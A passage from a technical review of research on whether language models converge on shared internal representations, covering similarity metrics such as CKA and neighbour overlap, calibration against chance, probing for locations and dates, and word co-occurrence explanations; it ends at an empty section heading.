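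Huh and colleagues also give an idealized argument for convergence. They assume that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one piece of text, with no information lost, so any two events occur together equally often in images and in text. Some training methods push the dot product of two observations' vectors towards the log of how much more often the observations occur together than chance would predict. An image model and a text model trained this way would therefore end up with the same dot products, up to a constant. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions lose information and that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their tests, image and text models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

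*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The claim can be reworded to avoid this objection, because the idealized argument does identify a class of representations, namely those whose dot products match the statistics of events. But the reworded claim implies that every distance matches across models, which is a much stronger condition than sharing some nearest neighbours.

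### Neighbours and distances in a small example

The difference between the two kinds of agreement is visible with five words and vectors of a single coordinate.

| | cat | dog | car | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 20 |

In both models, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours, as are "car" and "truck", and the nearest neighbour of "ship" is "truck". If each word's list contains only its nearest neighbour, the similarity score is a perfect 1. But in model A "ship" is far from all the other words, while in model B the animals are far from the vehicles. The distance from "dog" to "car", for example, is 2 in A and 16 in B.

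Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is sensitive to this difference. The linear version takes three steps.

1. In each model, subtract the average vector from every vector.
2. In each model, compute the dot product of every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. This gives one square table of numbers per model.
3. Treat each table as a single long vector and take the cosine between the two.

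The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the five words it is 0.43. When vectors have only one coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows of positions. CKA can also be high when the neighbour lists differ. If two models had the same two tight clusters, far apart, but different arrangements inside each cluster, CKA would be nearly 1 and the neighbour lists could be largely different.

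Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's vectors changes neither score, but stretching one coordinate can change both. For instance, the CKA between the unembeddings of the two equivalent four-token models in the earlier example is 0.80. A score below 1 is therefore no evidence against linear equivalence.

### Calibrating scores against shuffled data

Huh and colleagues say they tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. Other researchers reported that CKA rises with model size, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that most of this rise is an artefact with two causes.

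CKA scores depend partly on width, the number of dimensions in a model's vectors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other inputs, and any two such tables of dot products look alike. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d dimensions each, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real models' vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width. Nearest-neighbour scores are mostly unaffected by width, because their chance level depends on the length of the neighbour lists and the number of inputs.

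The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers. The highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 100, so deeper models tend to look more alike even without any real similarity.

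Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and recompute the highest score over all layer pairs. Repeating this hundreds of times gives the range of scores that chance produces. They take a threshold τ near the top of that range, which chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, and turn an observed score s into

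(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model, using the same number of captioned images as Huh and colleagues. The table shows the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity score.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
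| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, lists of 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, lists of 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction for chance, the growth of neighbour overlap remains, but the growth of CKA largely disappears. Even so, all 204 pairs were more similar than chance under both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues replace the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

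*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adds that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Part of the evidence is that a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs fell to chance level after calibration. That test may have had little to detect, because almost no pair of inputs is close enough to count in either model. The paper does not undermine most of Huh and colleagues' data, since they relied on neighbour overlap, but it does weaken the inference from shared neighbours to a shared model of reality.

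### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models share a list of attributes, which could explain why models would share neighbours but not distances. A photograph of a black dog on a beach has the attributes black, dog and beach, and lacks thousands of others. The paper uses the additive decomposition with noise, so an input's vector is roughly the sum of its attributes' directions, each with its own strength.

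An input's attributes depend only on the input, while the directions and strengths with which a model represents them depend on its architecture and training. If each input has few attributes, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs' representations lies between two fixed multiples of the number of attributes they share. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore close together in every good model, but the exact distances vary with the strengths.

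Bangachev and colleagues tested several predictions. They trained sparse autoencoders on different models and found that the sparse features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original vectors did. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the rest consistently raised agreement, as expected if models differ partly by a constant bias. Language models also agreed more with text-embedding models about common words than about rare ones. This pattern fits noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has about half the noise.

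Their account connects overall similarity to concept directions more closely than any other in this debate. But their comparison of sparse features again produces an overall score for a set of inputs and doesn't match features one by one. Two models could score well with different attributes, as long as those attributes group the same inputs together. That possibility is hard to dismiss because autoencoders trained on the same model find different features when their starting weights differ.

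Bangachev and colleagues also question the width argument. In the wider models they studied, the directions for different attributes were closer to perpendicular, although the original vectors were not. Less interference between attributes would make models more similar, so greater width may produce some real convergence. This objection applies more to the theory of random vectors than to the calibration, which shuffles the models' actual vectors.

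*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two contrasts. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. Either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other didn't. To separate them, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. Building the tree involves linking the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair already connected by a path, until all the inputs are connected. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

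For the five words, both models give the tree cat–dog–car–truck–ship, so the tree score is 1, while CKA is 0.43. You et al. found something similar in real vision and language models. After calibration, both neighbour overlap and tree overlap grew with model capacity. They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this penalty stricter, the growth in both overlaps flattened.

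The stricter penalties require the two lengths of a link to match very closely. In the "moderate" setting, a link keeps about 37% of its weight if the lengths differ by 1%, and less than 0.01% if they differ by 10%. In the tolerant setting, a link loses only about a tenth of its weight when the lengths differ by 10%. So the flattening shows that models don't agree closely on distances, but they could still agree roughly.

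### Whether calibration removed too much

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both studies and order the measures by strength. Identical distances guarantee identical neighbours and trees, but neither of those guarantees the other. In their view, the Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest kind of similarity, while the evidence for it comes from measures near the weak end. Later studies disagree partly because they use different measures of intermediate strength.

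Their first objection concerns the highest score over all layers. Calibration compares the best real score with the best shuffled score, which can come from different layers. The invented numbers below illustrate the problem.

| | Layer 1: score, chance level | Layer 2: score, chance level | Calibrated maximum | Layer 1 calibrated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
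| Larger model | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

In layer 1, the larger model has more real similarity to any model it is compared with. But layer 2 sets the chance level for the maximum, and that level rises faster, so the calibrated maximum falls.

Shi and colleagues show that this chance level grows with effective dimension, roughly the number of directions a model's vectors spread over. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from a correlation of 0.68 to one of −0.85, though these correlations rest on few models because LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes. They could predict the drop from each model's vectors separately. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend of calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign.

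Gröger and colleagues' results fit this objection. Unbiased CKA already subtracts most of the effect of width, yet its trend still fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Width therefore can't explain much of that fall, and the remaining explanation is the maximum over layers. Some of the correction may be legitimate, since deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. But a calibration designed to prevent false claims of similarity isn't necessarily a fair measure of how similarity grows. A trend that keeps its sign at two layers is also a modest result. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

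Their second objection is that a spanning tree captures little global structure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-word tree, three of the four links are nearest-neighbour links, and only dog–car joins the two groups. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the number didn't clearly increase with model size. You and colleagues' tree score is therefore mostly another measure of shared nearest neighbours.

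Shi and colleagues offer their own explanation of why distances might differ. They prove, for a simple kind of learner, that with enough data two training objectives can produce the same order of distances but different distances, because each objective applies a different increasing function to the same underlying relation. Tests on that kind of learner confirmed the main predictions, but results from ordinary trained networks contradicted several of them. The explanation is plausible but unproven for the models this report considers.

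### Similarity between untrained models

Calibration against shuffled data tests whether two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, but it can't show that they learned to do so. Usama and Chang (2026) addressed this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by running 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness through 14 language models and through untrained versions of them with random weights. They compared the internal vectors at the last token of each problem.

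| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, lists of 5 | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models diverge from a common starting point. They attribute the similarity that remains to shared architecture and data statistics rather than to convergence on a model of reality.

Architecture can produce similarity because an untrained transformer still combines the tokens of a text in a regular way. It gives each token a random vector, and its attention steps average the preceding tokens almost evenly. The vector at the last position is then roughly the last token's vector plus an average of the others. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product between two such averages depends mainly on how many tokens the texts share. "A train travels 60 miles" and "a train travels 80 miles" would be neighbours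 in almost any untrained transformer, while a paraphrase with no words in common would be far from both.

Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where no mixing between tokens has happened yet. An exact zero is what we would expect if all 800 prompts ended in the same token, such as a colon after "Answer", because each model would then give every prompt the same vector, leaving no differences to compare. Usama and Chang attribute the zero to the models' different token lists. But if the last words varied, prompts ending in the same word would still have identical vectors within each model, whatever its token list, and that would push CKA well above zero. If all the prompts did end in the same token, all the differences between problems at later layers come from earlier tokens, as the averaging account requires.

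The width effect may also account for some of the 0.864. The study used 800 inputs and models with thousands of dimensions, and did not correct for width. Gröger and colleagues fed random inputs to unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. If training concentrates a model's vectors along fewer directions, this effect would inflate trained models' scores less, which alone could put them below untrained ones. But CKA's weakness does not explain all of the similarity between untrained models, because they also share many nearest neighbours. Their overlap is 0.592, while chance overlap for lists of five among 800 problems is about 0.006.

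The result therefore supports the negative half of Usama and Chang's conclusion, but not the other half. High similarity between trained models doesn't show that they have learned the same concepts, since models that have learned nothing can score higher. But trained models may agree less overall because their similarity depends more on meaning and less on shared words, and the score doesn't distinguish between these two sources of agreement. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, above the untrained figure, so whether training raises or lowers similarity seems to depend on the layer. A better test would use paraphrases or translations, where shared tokens no longer raise the score.

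They found that CKA between trained models was 0.875 in the layers before a correct answer becomes readable and 0.274 in the layers after. They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), and they take this as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. This second difference is small, and it reverses for the mathematics problems. It also compares different sets of inputs, so it might reflect how varied the texts in each set are rather than what the models understand.

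### What a similarity score says about shared concepts

The choice of inputs can change a similarity score greatly. Dropping "ship" from the five words raises the CKA between the same two models from 0.43 to 0.93. Neighbour scores also depend on the inputs. A terrier's ten nearest neighbours might be other dogs among a thousand photographs, but terriers on lawns among a million. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and co-workers found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs if the lists stay the same length. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the finer comparison, since a list of fixed length then covers only closer neighbours. When the lists grew in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable in the cases they tested. A score such as 0.16 therefore depends on the inputs and the list length as well as the two models.

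A similarity score also reflects everything the vectors encode, weighted by how much each thing makes them vary. Suppose two models represented truthfulness identically, along a direction with 1% of the variation in their vectors, and the other 99% lay along a direction that was unrelated in the two models. With enough inputs, CKA would be only about 0.0001, even though the models shared the concept. A perfect CKA would mean that rotating and rescaling one model's centred vectors gives the other's, but this map, like any linear map, would match blends of concepts as well as individual ones. A score below that doesn't show which concepts the models share.

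Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a philosophical version of the objection, based on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when the person sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. It also can't determine whether the state is about the dog or the pattern of light on the retina. Comparing two systems doesn't help, because two people could have matching states and make matching mistakes. Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores are compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, whatever those structures are about.

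They cite Gröger and colleagues' result as a practical case of the same problem. The connection is loose, because calibration shows how often two models would look similar by chance, while Fodor's puzzle remains even when the similarity is not due to chance.

One influential answer to Fodor is that a state's function determines its content. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs, and it is wrong when a horse triggers it. In classical versions of this view, functions come from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and a record of successful use. To apply this version to a model, researchers would have to identify the internal states that carry the content, find which later parts of the network use them, and show how they contribute to success or failure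 at a task. Unlike steering experiments, which provide some of this evidence, a similarity score provides none because it only compares vectors that the models have already produced.

In language models, the ambiguity arises for almost any concept. Nearly every passage about dogs, for example, contains words like "dog", "bark" and "leash". Two models could therefore agree completely on which passages are alike whether their vectors track animals or which words tend to occur together.

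## Word co-occurrence as an alternative explanation

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other in a text. "Dog" co-occurs with "leash" much more often than "ship" does, and a next-token predictor has to learn many such regularities. Models from different companies learn them from much the same public text. According to the co-occurrence objection, this is enough to explain why the models share concept directions, even if none of them has learned anything about the world the text describes.

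Location and date are good test cases for the objection. Both are facts about the world with exact numerical values, and researchers have measured how well language models and simple word statistics encode them.

### Reading locations and dates from a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names with known locations or dates. They ran each name through models in the Llama-2 family, recorded the internal vector at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from that vector. The table gives R² on new names for the smallest and largest models. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

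| Dataset | Names | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

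Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have learned the "basic ingredients of a world model" and not just a huge collection of superficial statistics.

They also pointed out a weakness in the evidence. Suppose a model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude. The probe would then put every place near the middle of its country, but the map would come from the labels used to fit the probe, not from the model.

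Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place in that country, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. In the largest model, this share averaged 7% with the country included and 16% with it left out, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to place the missing country correctly relative to the others, but not in absolute terms. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because features for larger regions could have the same effect.

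Their causal evidence is more limited. In the seven-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

### What static word embeddings recover

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the tests on worldwide places and historical figures with the same names, training and test split, and type of probe, but replaced the model's internal vectors with static word embeddings. Each name's vector was the average of the vectors for its words, so "Victoria" contributed the same vector to the name of a lake as to the name of a queen.

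Averaged over latitude and longitude, R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for word2vec and 0.59 for fastText, another static method. For year of death, the values were 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57. (Between 85% and 92% of the places and nearly all the people had at least one word with a vector.) Fixed word associations therefore account for about half the variation in both location and year of death, while the Llama-2 probes account for 88–91% of the variation in location and 79–84% in year of death.

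To see where the geographic information comes from, Barenholtz looked for common words whose similarity to a place's name correlates with its coordinates. Names of places further east were more similar to "learnt", "organising" and "centred", so a longitude probe could work partly by detecting British spelling. Names of places further west were more similar to "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities, and names of places further south were more similar to "dengue".

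Static embeddings also share much of this information with the language models. In a variation on the transfer experiments, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from static embeddings to the internal vectors of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, then subtracted the map's predictions from those vectors. This removed at most a third of the variation in the internal vectors, but R² for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference.

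The static-embedding baseline also weakens claims about inner states. Valen Tagliabue and co-workers reported in 2026 that a direction in each of 25 language models separates sentences about pain from control sentences, including some about fear. A similar direction in static embeddings ranked a random pain sentence above a random control 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for the language models. However, the static direction was much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (66–71%), which Tagliabue and co-workers say all 25 models could do.

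Nicholas Sofroniew and co-workers found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never name the emotion. Their stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used a replication with twelve emotions. Static embeddings identified the right emotion for 41–51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still contain many of the words that usually appear near it.

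Similar caution applies to *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026). It defines a time axis as the difference between the embeddings of texts from the two ends of a period, then ranks other texts along it. One dataset consists of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. Speeches from the same few years mention the same people and events, so word associations could also put them in roughly the right order. For news articles, the paper also builds axes from randomly chosen texts, which controls for chance but not for shared vocabulary.

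### Order within countries and centuries

The language models still do much better than static embeddings on places and dates. To find out why, Barenholtz separated finding the right country or century from getting the order right within it, since R² combines the two. To measure order, Barenholtz subtracted each country's or century's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left.

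| | Latitude / longitude, R² | Correlation within countries | Year of death, R² | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True group average | 0.96 / 0.97 | – | 1.00 | – |

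The last row shows that R² depends little on fine detail. Using only the average position of each place's country as the prediction gives a higher R² than any language model achieves. Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting. Richer word associations would probably improve coarse sorting too, since places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions.

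But the low correlations within countries understate what the models contain. Almost all the variation in coordinates is between countries, so getting the order within a country right barely improves the fit of a probe trained on every place. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's internal vectors everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static embeddings could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains a fair amount of regional information that these static embeddings can't account for.

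That information may consist of word associations rather than a map. Gurnee and Tegmark note that about a quarter of the place names in their world dataset include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Associations with Iowa would be enough to locate that county roughly within the United States.

The century test is harder to interpret. The deaths span nearly 2,800 years, and Llama-2's median error is 95 years, so we shouldn't expect the model to order people within the same century by date of death. Sorting people into the right century out of more than two dozen already requires a coarse timeline. The test therefore distinguishes coarse from fine knowledge of dates, but doesn't show whether that knowledge comes from word associations or a representation of time.

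Barenholtz also left out whole continents when fitting the probes. For every representation, the probes then predicted the missing coordinates worse than guessing their average would have, with R² between −0.94 and −0.03. For missing periods of history, the language models did slightly better than guessing the average (R² of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2), and the static embeddings did worse.

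### Static vectors for identified places and people

When word vectors are averaged, "Victoria" contributes the same vector whether the name refers to the lake or the queen. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, a static method that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. Lake Victoria and the queen then have separate vectors. These vectors covered 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and the table compares all the methods on those names only.

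| | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

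The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and Llama-2's on year of death. So for dates, most of the apparent benefit of a large language model may come from working out who a name refers to. On coordinates, however, the typical error of the article vectors is twice Pythia's. Two methods can have the same R² even if one is much more precise for most places, because R² depends heavily on the largest errors.

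Barenholtz draws limited conclusions from the comparison. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because they start with the correct entity already identified and come from Wikipedia, which is also the main source of the datasets. But averaged word vectors ignore word order and give each word a single meaning, so their results are a lower bound on what word associations can achieve. The comparison shows that successful probing doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, but it doesn't show that language models lack such a representation. It has no bearing on causal findings, such as the effect of the release-date neuron, and it covers no model larger than the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2.

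### Why the months form a circle

The static baseline shows that word statistics contain information about places and dates, but it doesn't explain why different models arrange this information in the same shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives some of these shapes from the statistics. Its main example is the months of the year, which many language models place around a circle in calendar order.

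1. *The statistics have a symmetry.* In English Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends to a good approximation only on the interval between them. January and March co-occur about as much, relative to chance, as May and July.
2. *Static embeddings reproduce the statistics.* In methods such as word2vec, as in Huh and colleagues' idealized argument, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates the log of their co-occurrence relative to chance. Put these logs in a matrix with a row and a column for every word. The coordinates of the word vectors then come from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, multiplied by the square root of its scaling factor, the eigenvalue.
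3. *The symmetry determines the eigenvectors.* If the entries depend only on the separation around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves.

The third step takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose n words are equally spaced around a circle, and the entry for words i and j is C(j − i), where C(m) = C(−m). Multiply the matrix by the list whose jth number is cos(2πkj/n), for some whole number k. Writing j = i + m, the ith number in the result is

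Σ C(m)·cos(2πk(i + m)/n) = cos(2πki/n)·Σ C(m)·cos(2πkm/n) − sin(2πki/n)·Σ C(m)·sin(2πkm/n),

where the sums run over all n separations m. The last sum is zero, because the terms for m and −m cancel. What remains is the original cosine list multiplied by the constant Σ C(m)·cos(2πkm/n), so the list is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. The same steps show that the sine list is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

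Suppose a co-occurrence matrix for the four seasons has an entry of 2 for each season with itself, 1 for each pair of neighbouring seasons, and 0 for each pair of opposite seasons.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For k = 1, the cosine list is (1, 0, −1, 0) and the sine list is (0, 1, 0, −1). The matrix doubles both. Scaling each list to length one and multiplying by the square root of 2 gives back the same numbers, so spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These points are evenly spaced on a circle, in seasonal order. Every season also has a coordinate equal to 1, which doesn't affect the shape. With it, the dot product of spring and summer is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1, as in the table.

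Sines and cosines appear whatever the values of C, but the circle is the dominant pattern only if words that are close together co-occur more than words that are far apart, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. The twelve months also produce faster, weaker waves, which bend the circle into a saddle shape. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in the internal vectors of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states.

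The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a date from a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can come very close to a straight line. This might partly explain why probes failed on continents left out of their training data, since a sum that is nearly straight over one range can bend away outside it. If so, we can infer little from that failure about whether a model has a map.

Word statistics might even explain why angles recur across models, which the output distribution can't explain. Word2vec learns two sets of word vectors. The statistics determine these only up to an invertible matrix, so vectors that place the months on an ellipse would fit as well as vectors that place them on a circle. Karkada and colleagues get a circle by assuming that the two sets are balanced when training starts, and they show that training keeps them balanced. If something similar happens in language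 models, models trained on text with the same statistics would share angles as well as directions.

Language models can also use context to tell a word's meanings apart, which static embeddings can't. "May" is a verb as well as a month, which pushes its static vector out of the circle formed by the other months. In Gemma 2, this distortion fades once the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

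### Removing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months appear together, it should disappear without that information. Karkada and colleagues tested this by replacing every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence matrix with the value for words that co-occur only by chance. They deleted no sentences, although their abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, so the statistics linking months to other words stayed intact. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original entries.

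This result depends on the limited number of dimensions. With enough dimensions, the embeddings could reproduce the edited matrix exactly, and the pattern would be missing from them too. But embeddings with only 1,000 dimensions keep the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, including the time of year.

To explain this, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable that affects many words. "Ski" is more common around December and "beach" around August. If word i is most common at time tᵢ, its probability is

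P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g peaks at zero. They also assume that t mediates between the words. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the separation between the two words' times. The symmetry that the first argument took as given is now a consequence of the hidden variable.

This also explains why the circle is robust. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the twelve months' co-occurrences with each other fill only 144 entries in the matrix. With enough seasonal words, changing those entries barely affects the pattern. In a direct test that again left out these co-occurrences, adding just ten seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, did not recover it.

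In an earlier experiment, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and co-workers removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Static embeddings trained on the remaining text could still complete analogies with those words. Information about such a relation is evidently spread redundantly through the vocabulary, even if no single word is enough to identify it.

### Linear structure and the frequency of facts

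For facts about particular people and places, direct co-occurrence seems to matter more. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) studies relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation, it uses eight examples to build a single linear map from the model's internal vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the vector that produces the object ("trumpet").

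They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give another example's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed. They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion).

In the OLMo models, the causality score for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects co-occurred. The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Above a certain number of co-occurrences, the average score exceeded 0.9.

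| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |

In OLMo, relations above the threshold tended to have good linear maps even after only 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens, so frequency seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

A model can know a fact without storing it linearly, as the example of stars and their constellations shows. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. With a few examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes as definitely as Paris is in France, so the difference probably comes from how much people write about each.

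The link between the quality of linear maps and the frequency of terms in training data carries over from one model to another. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo that uses the quality of the maps to estimate how often a term appears in the training data. On GPT-J, its estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a similar predictor based on how confidently and accurately the model recalled the facts.

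These findings partly support the objection. Models trained on similar text will tend to represent the same relations linearly, because those relations are common in their data. But the evidence is correlational. Frequent relations, such as those about countries, may differ from rare ones in other ways, and more mentions also give a model more chances to learn the fact itself.

### The reply that statistics reflect the world

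Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept all of this and reply that co-occurrence has this structure because the world has the same structure. "Ski" appears near "December" because snow falls in winter in the places that most English text describes. Descriptions of Kenyan towns share vocabulary because the towns share a climate, a government and a history. On this view, a model learns about the world through word statistics, so showing that it uses them doesn't show that it has learned only about words.

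Karkada and colleagues' work on months best supports this reply, although they don't discuss natural abstractions. In their account, the circle exists because the time of year affects many words at once, and it remains when the direct evidence is removed. The circle thus summarizes many scattered observations without depending on any particular few. This is close to what Wentworth means by an abstraction, and his hypothesis doesn't require a learner to know why there are seasons.

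However, if counting word pairs is enough to produce a direction, then finding the direction in a language model is no evidence of a deeper model of the world. As in the transfer experiments, agreement between models trained on much of the same text is also little evidence that a learner with different data would share the direction.

The statistics also mix facts with human choices. British spelling helps to predict longitude, and the division of the year into twelve named months is a convention. Even when the underlying variable is real, the text can distort it. In static embeddings of years, Karkada and colleagues found kinks at the two world wars, which come from the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars and not from anything unusual about time.

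The co-occurrence objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, but shared directions alone now support it much less than they seemed to. The time of year plausibly shapes the geometry by affecting which words appear together in text. For any other direction, someone would have to show that the word patterns behind it also come from structure in the world.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

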